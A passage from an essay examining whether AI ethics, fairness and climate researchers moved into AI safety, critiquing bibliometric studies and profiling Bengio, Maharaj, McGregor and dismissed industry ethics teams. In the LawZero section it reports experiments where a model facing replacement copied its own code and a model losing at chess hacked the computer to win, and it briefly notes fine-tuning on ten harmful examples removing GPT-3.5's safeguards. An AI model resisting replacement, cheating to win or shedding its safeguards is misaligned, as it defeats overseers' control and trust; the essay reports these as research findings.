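Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because any keyword in it would make one of them mixed. If Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, there would be no links between the fields and homophily would be 100%. They must therefore have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics, perhaps according to which keywords each author used more. That undermines their reading of the 83.1%, that these collaborations join authors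 "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

The figure is probably also too high because co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together. If Ana has two papers and wrote one of them with Dev, roughly half of her label comes from that paper, and the same may be true of his. Co-authors therefore tend to get matching labels even when their own interests differ. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but this also removes the resemblance that shared papers create, so the comparison makes the divide look wider than it is. A fairer test would recalculate each author's label without the shared paper.

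The 51% may also be too high, because the safety list includes broad terms such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "misinformation". A fairness researcher whose abstract mentions validation counts as a mixed author even if they have never worked on AI safety. But if only a third of the mixed authors had worked in both fields, they would still make up about one in six authors in the network, which is hard to reconcile with two communities that are closed to each other.

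Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels and left the co-author links unchanged. Prolific authors are on most of the short routes between any two groups in a network like this one, so less than two percentage points of the concentration is specific to the divide between safety and ethics. The gap is wider for the top 1% of authors, who are on 58.0% of the chains in the real network and 52.9% after shuffling.

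The evidence that the connection is fragile is also weak. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 50 best-connected authors, the top 1% carried only 13.2% of the chains, but with shuffled labels the figure fell just as far, to 14.1%. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised overall homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which gives somewhat better support to the idea that busy authors do much of the crossing between the fields.

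Distances between authors in the network show a more complicated pattern than two opposing camps. The table gives the share of author pairs who are linked through a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the last column, 16.9% of the pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which suggests some separation. But an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered across many small groups, while safety researchers are more closely connected to one another.

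### Whether papers discuss the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) searched 3,555 papers for signs that ethics and safety researchers read and argue with one another, even if they don't write papers together. Half were ethics papers, which included everything from FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES) since both began in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so they built the other half from an earlier collection of safety papers and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They stopped collecting papers in July 2025.

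A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes of engagement. The numbers of papers are in brackets.

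| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation (32) | Critical bridging (59) |
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement (3,373) | Compartmentalised coexistence (72) |

In radical confrontation, a paper engages with the other field to reject its view of the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include Gebru and Torres's argument that attention to future threats obscures harm that AI already does. In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper acknowledges both sets of concerns without examining whether they conflict. Critical bridging involves examining the disagreements while still looking for problems that both fields could work on. For instance, a paper might use reward modelling, a safety technique for teaching a system what people prefer, to study the ethical question of whose preferences the system should follow.

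Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scores don't measure whether anyone refused. A paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2 for engagement and still counts as disengaged. Only 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Somebody who proposes a better fairness metric has little reason to discuss loss of control. The 95.4% figure mostly reflects how few researchers write papers about the relationship between the two fields, which is probably true of most neighbouring fields.

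Among the few researchers who engage with the other field, those in ethics are more inclined to confront it, while those in safety are more inclined to combine the two. Radical confrontation accounts for 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, and critical bridging for 21 ethics papers and 38 safety papers. This fits the asymmetry that Häggström described, although the numbers are small and the classification is uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

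Nearly a third of the critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and human values, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with making models robust to attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Critical bridging papers raise discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (47% compared with 35%), but papers in all three rarer modes are less likely to contribute a technique for measuring or reducing unfairness. The second difference could be due to chance. If it is real, people who write across the divide bring the concerns of fairness research more often than its techniques.

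Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked whether the fields are becoming more alike. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, or vector, and measured the similarity between pairs of papers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Two papers whose vectors point the same way score 1, and unrelated papers score near 0. The average similarity between the fields has risen over the years, and safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper more than ethics papers have moved towards the typical safety paper.

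Under the continuity account, we would expect the two fields' abstracts to become more alike if fairness researchers had brought their questions with them. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. Both fields have also begun studying language models, which probably makes their abstracts more similar regardless of who writes them.

### How much each field publishes

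In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether research on harm to Black people had grown along with AI safety. They took all 69,290 papers accepted for the main programmes of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and used a language model to sort them by main subject, based on their titles and abstracts.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Its share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025.

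The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences as a whole grew almost threefold. The displacement account might have led one to expect a decline. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics' share of papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while safety's had reached 6.4%.

About 97% of the 2,182 safety papers in the study appeared at the machine learning and language conferences. Only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO (a smaller meeting on equity and access). About two-thirds of ethics papers also appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, so a fairness researcher who wanted to write about safety would not have needed to find new venues.

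Silva and Oduro recorded what kinds of method and evidence each abstract mentioned. A paper could count under several headings.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inner workings of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
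| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety papers almost never use evidence from people, which is the subject of the survey by Bo and colleagues. Such evidence is also fairly uncommon in ethics papers, most of which rely on automated metrics. A fairness researcher with a quantitative background could probably have moved into safety without learning a new standard of evidence, but one who worked with interviews or audits would have found few safety papers to use as models. The fields differ more in whom they write about. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 78% of ethics abstracts but about 11% of safety abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

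All of these numbers depend on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro defined it narrowly, to match the safety policies of the leading AI companies, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misaligned goals, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, and they put work on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate category. They acknowledge that "race research is classified as ethics" partly follows from their definition, so they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

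The definition used affects how the same paper is classified. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers with those of Roytburg and Miller. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Silva and Oduro put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. As a result, Roytburg and Miller found about equal numbers of safety and ethics papers over the six years, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers.

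Some of the growth in the count also comes from the narrow definition itself. Work on making a model robust to attack counts as reliability if the model classifies images and as safety if it is a language model. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and ran similar experiments on chatbots in 2025 would be counted as a new safety researcher without changing the question they studied. A fairness researcher who kept measuring racial bias, but now in a language model at an AI company, would still be counted under ethics. The narrow count misses such fairness researchers, who are the most typical movers on the continuity account.

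Silva and Oduro's corpus excludes workshops, preprints and company reports. Only 28 of their safety papers deal with deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or the control of untrusted systems. This count is a poor measure of how much research of this kind exists, because safety researchers often publish it outside conferences. A fairness researcher who joined a company to test models for dangerous capabilities might not appear in these data.

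In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared research from five leading AI companies and six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial pressure and concern about existential risk.

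This is good evidence of displacement among the topics of company research. It doesn't show what happened to the companies' bias researchers, who may have left, changed subject, stopped publishing or become a smaller part of a growing staff.

### Who writes about AI and society

Technical researchers may also have taken up questions about society without anyone arriving from another field. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, tested whether teams with social scientists still drive such work. They examined 101,919 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024. Their definition of societal research is broader than safety and ethics combined. It includes fairness, privacy and safety, but also applications to health care, misinformation or the environment.

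They trained a classifier to recognise sentences that express an ethical or social concern, and ran it on abstracts, introductions and conclusions. They also looked up every author's other publications. If at least 90% of these belonged to one broad area, such as computer science or the social sciences and humanities, they gave the author that label. Otherwise, they gave the author two labels. These labels let them separate teams of only computer scientists from mixed teams.

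On average, 20.9% of the sentences written by teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar expressed a social concern, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. But the share of all such sentences that came from computer-science-only teams rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The proportion of teams made up only of computer scientists hardly changed, so they must have been writing about society more often.

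Markus and colleagues suggest several reasons: conferences have begun to ask for statements about social impact, the field has turned from basic methods to applications, and some people with a background in computer science now do what amounts to social science. Under any of these explanations, a field can take on new concerns without new people. AI safety may have grown at machine learning conferences partly in the same way, as researchers already there chose new subjects.

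The study cannot show whether fairness researchers were among them. Many people who publish on fairness are computer scientists by training, so they would have the same label before and after a move into safety. The study also gives each author a single label for the whole period, even someone who began as a sociologist and later turned to machine learning.

The text-extraction software also failed to find the abstract in 86% of the papers and the conclusion in 35%, although nearly every paper had at least one usable section. These gaps make the exact percentages less certain, but they are unlikely to have caused so large a shift between types of team.

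### Why these counts cannot show migration

The same totals for two fields can result from different amounts of movement between them. Suppose that ethics grows from 100 researchers in 2020 to 110 in 2025, while safety grows from 10 to 110. Safety's growth could come entirely from ethics researchers who switched fields and were replaced by newcomers, or entirely from people who had never worked in ethics.

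| | Nobody moves | Many people move |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics researchers in 2020 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety researchers in 2020 | 10 | 10 |
| Moved from ethics to safety | 0 | 40 |
| New recruits to ethics | 10 | 50 |
| New recruits to safety | 100 | 60 |
| Ethics researchers in 2025 | 110 | 110 |
| Safety researchers in 2025 | 110 | 110 |

In the right-hand column, ethics has lost 40% of its experienced researchers and replaced them with beginners. The totals are identical, and paper counts would be too if everyone published at the same rate. Silva and Oduro's finding that ethics held its share therefore does not rule out a serious loss of experienced researchers.

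The co-authorship network has a different weakness. It pools six years of papers, so a researcher who wrote about fairness until 2021 and about safety from 2023 looks the same as one who has always done both. Homophily, which measures how separate two groups are over a period, can also stay high even when people regularly move from one group to the other. If Dev, Eva and Femi all went into safety together and kept writing with one another, most links would still join people with the same label.

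### A study that could measure it

A migration study would have to follow careers author by author, with dates. It would need several things that none of the existing studies combines:

1. **A starting group chosen in advance.** This could be everyone who published at least two fairness or ethics papers between 2016 and 2020, wherever they ended up. A list of well-known movers cannot give a rate, because it leaves out the people who stayed.
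2. **A comparison group.** Safety's share of conference papers rose about thirteenfold in five years, so people of every background must have been entering it. If 8% of fairness researchers moved, and so did 8% of other machine learning researchers at the same career stage, a background in fairness made no difference.
3. **Dated papers and jobs.** Papers give one half of the record. The other half has to come from CVs, staff pages and archived copies of them, which would also help to separate people who share a name and to find those who stopped publishing.
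4. **Labels that do not depend on the author.** Coders should classify each paper without seeing who wrote it or when, under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety. They should record its question, method and vocabulary separately, so that relabelled work does not pass for a change of subject.
5. **Moves in every direction.** Some people go from safety to ethics, as Torres did, and others go back or leave research.

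The basic result would be a yearly rate:

rate of movement = people who changed from ethics to safety during the year / people in ethics at the start of the year

If 12 of 400 ethics researchers changed their main field to safety in 2023, the rate was 3%. Comparing this with the rate from safety to ethics would show whether researchers were moving in both directions or mostly in one.

Dates would also help to distinguish the three accounts. If a researcher starts publishing on loss of control a year before a company hires them, the employer's priorities cannot easily explain the shift. A change of mind becomes more likely, although some people change subject to get hired. If the shift comes only after the new job, that supports displacement. If the questions and methods stay the same and only the vocabulary changes, the continuity account fits best. Establishing motives would still require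 interviews.

Even this design would miss people who never entered ethics. To find them, researchers could record the field and year of the first paper by each student of an established fairness researcher. A rising share of first papers in safety would suggest that more students who might have entered ethics were starting their careers in safety instead.

No known study follows dated careers between the two fields in this way, although one may exist. The closest is *What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller project that a group of social science doctoral students posted online with a request for corrections. They mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that a small group of people with several affiliations held the network together. These people often moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

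That finding covers changes of employer within safety and doesn't show how many of the same people had once worked on fairness. A commenter on the post objected that 200 papers were a narrow base and that the selection reflected what a few safety circles regard as canonical. The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it, which was why they had asked for help.

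Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered papers, so someone doing a larger study could sort the work of their 2,328 mixed authors by date and count how many began in one field and ended up in the other. They would first need to replace the keyword labels, and the count would still leave out anyone who moved to a company and stopped publishing.

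## Researchers who came from climate, conservation and public-interest projects

Few people from climate or conservation work have left enough of a record to show whether their views, their jobs or the label for their work changed first. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, has left the fullest record.

### Yoshua Bengio

Climate was one of several sidelines for Bengio. He began his research career in 1986 and for most of it studied the principles of intelligence, giving little thought to misuse. In the 2010s he began applying machine learning to drug discovery, climate change and biases that could lead to discrimination. He had a small part in the best-known climate survey, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), which credits 12 of its 22 authors with writing the individual sections and Bengio with expert advice.

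Bengio still advocated forcefully for such work. On a panel at NeurIPS that December, which VentureBeat covered, he said climate projects "can potentially be much more impactful than one more incremental improvement in GANs", a type of image generator. He said researchers counted papers when they should be asking what they contributed to society.

Bengio had by then read the case for AI safety in a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way", as he wrote in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and expected large social benefits long before it arrived. His public-interest work did not lead him to AI safety, and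 his confidence in those benefits may have delayed his move into the field.

ChatGPT changed Bengio's forecast for human-level AI. When it came out in November 2022, he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within two months he was mostly impressed. GPT-4 was even better at deliberate reasoning, probably because OpenAI had used more computing power and data, not a new principle. Bengio now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that machines as capable as people would soon surpass them, because computers can share what they learn much faster. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, and a one-gigabit network link carries roughly 26 million times as much.

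He also worried about misuse, since a little extra training could turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He wrote that he could not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe when he thought of his 20-month-old grandchild. He also wrote that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his judgement.

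These reasons belong to the new-problem account, and none comes from climate or fairness research. Even so, Bengio's first plan sounded like more work for social good. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, he said he would turn to applications that were "not dangerous or very safe", particularly in health care or the environment (Snyder, 2023, *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI*). That November he took on what became the International AI Safety Report, which he still chairs. In March 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila because the administrative duties left too little time for safety research (Mila, 2025). He kept his professorship and his students.

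The pause letter came two years before that change of post, so an employer's priorities cannot explain Bengio's change of mind. He has not disowned his earlier concerns. In an interview with the podcast Obsolete, he called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

### LawZero

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. In *Introducing LawZero*, he gave experiments on recent models as a reason. In one, a model about to be replaced copied its own code to where its successor would run. In another, a model losing at chess hacked the computer to win.

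LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals and keep no memory between questions. Given some statements, it estimates the probability that another statement is true. It is trained to treat what people write as evidence about the writer, whose claims may be false. If a web page describes a mushroom as edible, the system should learn that somebody wrote this and separately estimate the probability that the mushroom is edible.

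Such a system could act as a guardrail for an AI agent that nobody fully trusts. Before the agent does anything, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if

P(harm | proposed action, known facts) > permitted limit

Suppose an agent short of disk space proposes deleting a folder. If there is a 2% chance that the folder holds the only copy of hospital records, and the limit is 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and set the limit. Those decisions resemble the ones fairness researchers faced with risk scores. The estimates also have to be reliable for actions unlike any in the training data, which is the problem of distributional shift again.

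Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his latest research had raised his optimism about a technical solution "by a big margin". Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that by July LawZero had about 40 staff and was working towards a guardrail that could be fitted to other companies' models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). It is unknown whether any of it would otherwise have gone to climate or fairness research.

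Sam Ramadori, one of LawZero's two presidents, came from climate technology. Before LawZero appointed him in June 2025 to run the organisation alongside Bengio, he was chief executive of BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to cut emissions from buildings. When he became president of BrainBox AI, he told the company that it was "a privilege" to contribute to the fight against climate change. BetaKit reported in *BrainBox AI CEO Sam Ramadori joins Yoshua Bengio's LawZero* that he left after the manufacturer Trane Technologies bought the company.

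Ramadori is an executive, though, and had worked at investment firms before BrainBox. When LawZero announced his appointment, it stressed his experience in growing organisations. He is an example of a manager moving from a climate company to a safety organisation, so his career is weak evidence of how researchers move.

### Tegan Maharaj

Tegan Maharaj, who also co-wrote the 2019 climate survey, has brought ecological ideas into AI safety while continuing to work in ecology. Maharaj has a first degree in biology and computer science and a doctorate in computer engineering, according to HEC Montréal's *Tegan Maharaj*, and now teaches at that business school and is a member of Mila.

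According to a profile on the Future of Life Institute's *Tegan Maharaj* page, Maharaj cares about existential safety because people are changing the world too fast for life to adapt and destroying the diversity that lets one species fill another's role. Time to adapt and that diversity helped life survive so much in the past that people easily assume it always will. The profile adds that AI could speed up the change in ways people understand and control less and less. This argument extends a conservationist's worry to AI, and it does not depend on AI having goals of its own.

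Maharaj's methods reflect the same interests. At the 2023 Stanford workshop on sociotechnical safety, Maharaj presented deep risk mapping, which combines deep learning with agent-based modelling. An agent-based model gives many simulated people, animals or companies rules of behaviour and lets them interact, which can produce effects that nobody wrote into the rules. Researchers can run the simulation many times to explore possible futures. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, lists the risks that Maharaj hopes to reveal this way, such as feedback loops in climate change and harms that accumulate for marginalised groups. A simulation can suggest where to look for such risks, but its forecasts depend on the accuracy of its rules, and records of past disasters offer few ways to check those forecasts.

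Maharaj also aims to develop small tests for particular behaviours, which outside auditors could run, and better ways of handling distributional shift. A 2025 profile by SCAI, a conference in Singapore, lists AI alignment among Maharaj's "ecological problems", alongside climate change and epidemiology. Maharaj's career fits the continuity account better than any other in this group.

### From wildfire to the AI Incident Database

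Sean McGregor wrote a doctoral thesis on wildfire and then founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. The thesis dealt with how managers of US national forests decide whether to put out a fire started by lightning. Putting it out protects timber and homes now, but the unburnt wood can feed a worse fire later. Letting it burn may leave a patchwork of younger and older trees, which is good for the forest, or it may destroy the whole landscape.

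McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, looked for a general policy for such fires. They treated the forest as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state of the land and earns a reward. The reward depends on whom one asks, because people who use a forest want different things from it. Their method worked in stages:

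1. Run a detailed but slow forest simulator a modest number of times.
2. Use the results to build a faster, approximate model.
3. Choose a reward function that represents one group's interests.
4. Search the approximate model for the policy that earns the most reward.
5. Check that policy in the detailed simulator.

A user could change the reward function and quickly see how the best policy changed. McGregor summed up the thesis's conclusion as "It's complicated" in *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety.

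The incident database also has to serve people who disagree. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presents the database, which McGregor built for the Partnership on AI, whose board is split between companies and civil-society groups. When members of the partnership discussed endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, they could not agree on whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people. McGregor therefore avoided giving an official account of each incident. The database numbers each incident and attaches reports from different sources. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports, which differed on how far the technology or the people were to blame. Different groups can add their own classifications, so a fairness organisation can label an incident "racial bias" while a consultancy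 labels it "policing".

A company about to launch automatic translation could search the database for "translate", a search that returned 40 reports in 2020. In one case, police arrested a man after automatic translation turned his post saying "good morning" into "attack them". Nobody could rule out such errors, but the company could at least tell readers that a machine had translated the text.

McGregor may have learned from his wildfire research to leave value judgements to the user. According to a biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024*, the database builds on his experience in AI safety, "as applied to wildfire suppression policy" among other subjects. The 2020 paper does not mention wildfire. It credits two other models, which certainly influenced the design. These are the US database of aviation accidents and a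 cybersecurity list that gives each known software flaw a number. The OECD biography also classes the wildfire research as safety, a label that the 2017 paper's summary does not use, so McGregor's move into AI safety may partly be a change of name.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to McGregor, and investigators can calculate such a rate because they know how far people fly. Nobody knows how many times AI systems are used, so the database gives no rate of harm:

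rate of harm = number of incidents / amount of use

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more common or more newsworthy. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. A record of past failures also cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet, which are the ones that most concern supporters of the new-problem account.

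McGregor has since moved closer to frontier models. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sean McGregor* page, he co-founded AVERI, which works on AI auditing, and leads work on testing AI agents at MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group.

The work of Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, McGregor's co-author on the wildfire paper, links fieldwork to a safety method more clearly. Dietterich worked on software that identifies insects from photographs to help ecologists monitor streams. Such software can identify only the species in its training data, and may confidently give any other species the wrong name. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2017, Dietterich used this as an example of a general safety problem. One remedy is to measure how unusual an input looks and have the system withhold an answer above some threshold. Setting the threshold too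 low sends too many ordinary insects to a human expert, but setting it too high lets new species through. Dietterich took up robust AI without giving up his earlier work, as he was also studying wildfire that year.

Two other researchers combined the subjects. Peter Henderson led a 2020 paper on how to report the energy use and carbon emissions of machine learning. In 2023 he co-wrote *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which tested the danger that had worried Bengio. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to get past its safeguards. Kush Varshney published *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* in 2016, while helping to run IBM's Science for Social Good programme. He did much of his fairness work later, also at IBM, including work on the company's fairness toolkit.

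### People who stayed in climate work

Sasha Luccioni worked with Bengio on one of Mila's climate projects but drew different conclusions from his about what to do next. *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019) proposed a tool that would show people their own street under water, in the hope of making them more willing to act. *ClimateGAN* (2021) describes the finished system, which first works out which parts of a photograph a flood would cover and then paints in the water. Luccioni, who led the public website built on the system, told Scientific American in *What AI Can Do for Climate Change* that people had become "a bit blasé" about disasters that happen to strangers.

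Luccioni also changed subject, from using AI to help the climate to measuring how much energy AI models use, and later joined the AI company Hugging Face. In a 2023 TED talk, Luccioni argued that concern about future existential risks distracts from harm AI is already doing, including its emissions and biases. Bengio and Luccioni had worked on the same project and seen the same new models, but they disagreed about how soon AI might become uncontrollable and whether that possibility should affect what researchers do today.

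Researchers also have practical reasons to stay. At the 2019 panel, Carla Gomes, who has worked on computational sustainability since 2008, warned that computer scientists who work alone produce "completely unrealistic" solutions. Useful climate work needs partners who know the field, and a researcher who has spent years finding them would lose much of the benefit by leaving. Mila still supports such research. Bengio's successor, Hugo Larochelle, told The Logic (2025) that he was encouraging more of it under the name "AI and x".

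### How common such moves are

The best-documented researchers changed different things.

| | Topic | Method | Employer | Beliefs about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Changed to safety | Still deep learning | Founded LawZero, kept his professorship | Changed in 2023, by his own account |
| Maharaj | Added safety to ecology | Simulations and tests for both | Universities throughout | No stated change |
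| McGregor | Changed to AI incidents | From optimisation to case records | From university to companies and non-profits | No stated change |

These few cases do not establish a pattern. The 2019 climate survey had 22 authors, and at least two of them (9%), Bengio and Maharaj, later worked on safety. The true share could be higher, since nobody has traced all the others. But without a comparison group, the share cannot show that an interest in climate made the move more likely.

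Nearly everyone in this section trained in machine learning before or while working on climate or conservation. A forester or climate scientist who learned machine learning on the job and then moved into AI safety would be better evidence of a route between the fields. Ramadori comes closest, but he joined AI safety to manage research.

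## Fairness researchers in company safety teams

Between 2020 and 2023, employers dismissed several of the best-known fairness researchers in industry or closed their teams, so these researchers had less choice about what to work on next than Bengio, Maharaj and McGregor did.

### Dismissals and closures

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Gebru left after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that the pause letter later cited. Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, each described the dispute in an email to colleagues. Platformer published both emails in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

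Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In November, a senior manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it by the 27th. Nobody would say who had objected, and her own manager could only read the criticisms to her from a confidential document. Dean wrote that Google's reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although they needed two weeks, and that it overlooked recent research on making large models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. According to VentureBeat, Gebru said that she had not offered to resign and that Google had fired her over an email. Missing references are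 usually a reason to revise a paper, so Dean's objections do not fully explain why Google wanted it withdrawn.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. A source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) said Mitchell had searched company email for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. According to The National, Google said Mitchell had broken its security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had created "a domino effect of trauma" for the team, in a post quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*. On the day Mitchell was fired, Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure. Google also put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical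 AI Team*.

Twitter's machine learning ethics team was among the first cut when Elon Musk began mass layoffs in November 2022. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who had lost their jobs, including the director, Rumman Chowdhury. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), where Chowdhury became a fellow, quotes her as saying that people mistook such teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they were doing "scientific work".

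Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers who helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team in October 2022 that Microsoft's top executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models into customers' hands "at a very high speed".

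The team had warned that Bing Image Creator could closely imitate an artist's work from a prompt with only the artist's name and a medium, such as painting. It proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft never did this, while the company said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Microsoft had already moved most of the team's original members to other groups, so the final layoffs removed far fewer people than the team had once employed. The company also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

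These events partly support the displacement account, because ethics teams did lose people and influence, although Google, Microsoft and Meta all told Fortune (2023) that ethics remained a cornerstone of their AI research. But the people involved blamed conflict with management, a new owner or the rush to sell products. None of them said a safety team had taken over their posts, and Google's dismissals came about two years before ChatGPT. The best-known people who lost their jobs did not join safety teams either. Gebru founded DAIR, Mitchell joined Hugging Face and Chowdhury went to Harvard.

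### DeepMind's list of risks

Ethics and safety researchers at DeepMind, which Google owned, worked together on a taxonomy of the harm that language models might do, which they published in late 2021. The 23 researchers included William Isaac, who had co-written *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of how predictive policing software can keep sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, and Zac Kenton, who had written about AI safety earlier that year, also worked on it.

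In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues gathered risks described in work on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as in civil-society reports and the news. They sorted 21 risks into six areas.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model assumes that every family has a father, a mother and a child |
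| Information hazards | It reveals private data from its training set |
| Misinformation harms | It gives bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | Somebody uses it to write scams or code for a cyberattack |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users trust it too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | It uses a lot of energy or makes some jobs worse |

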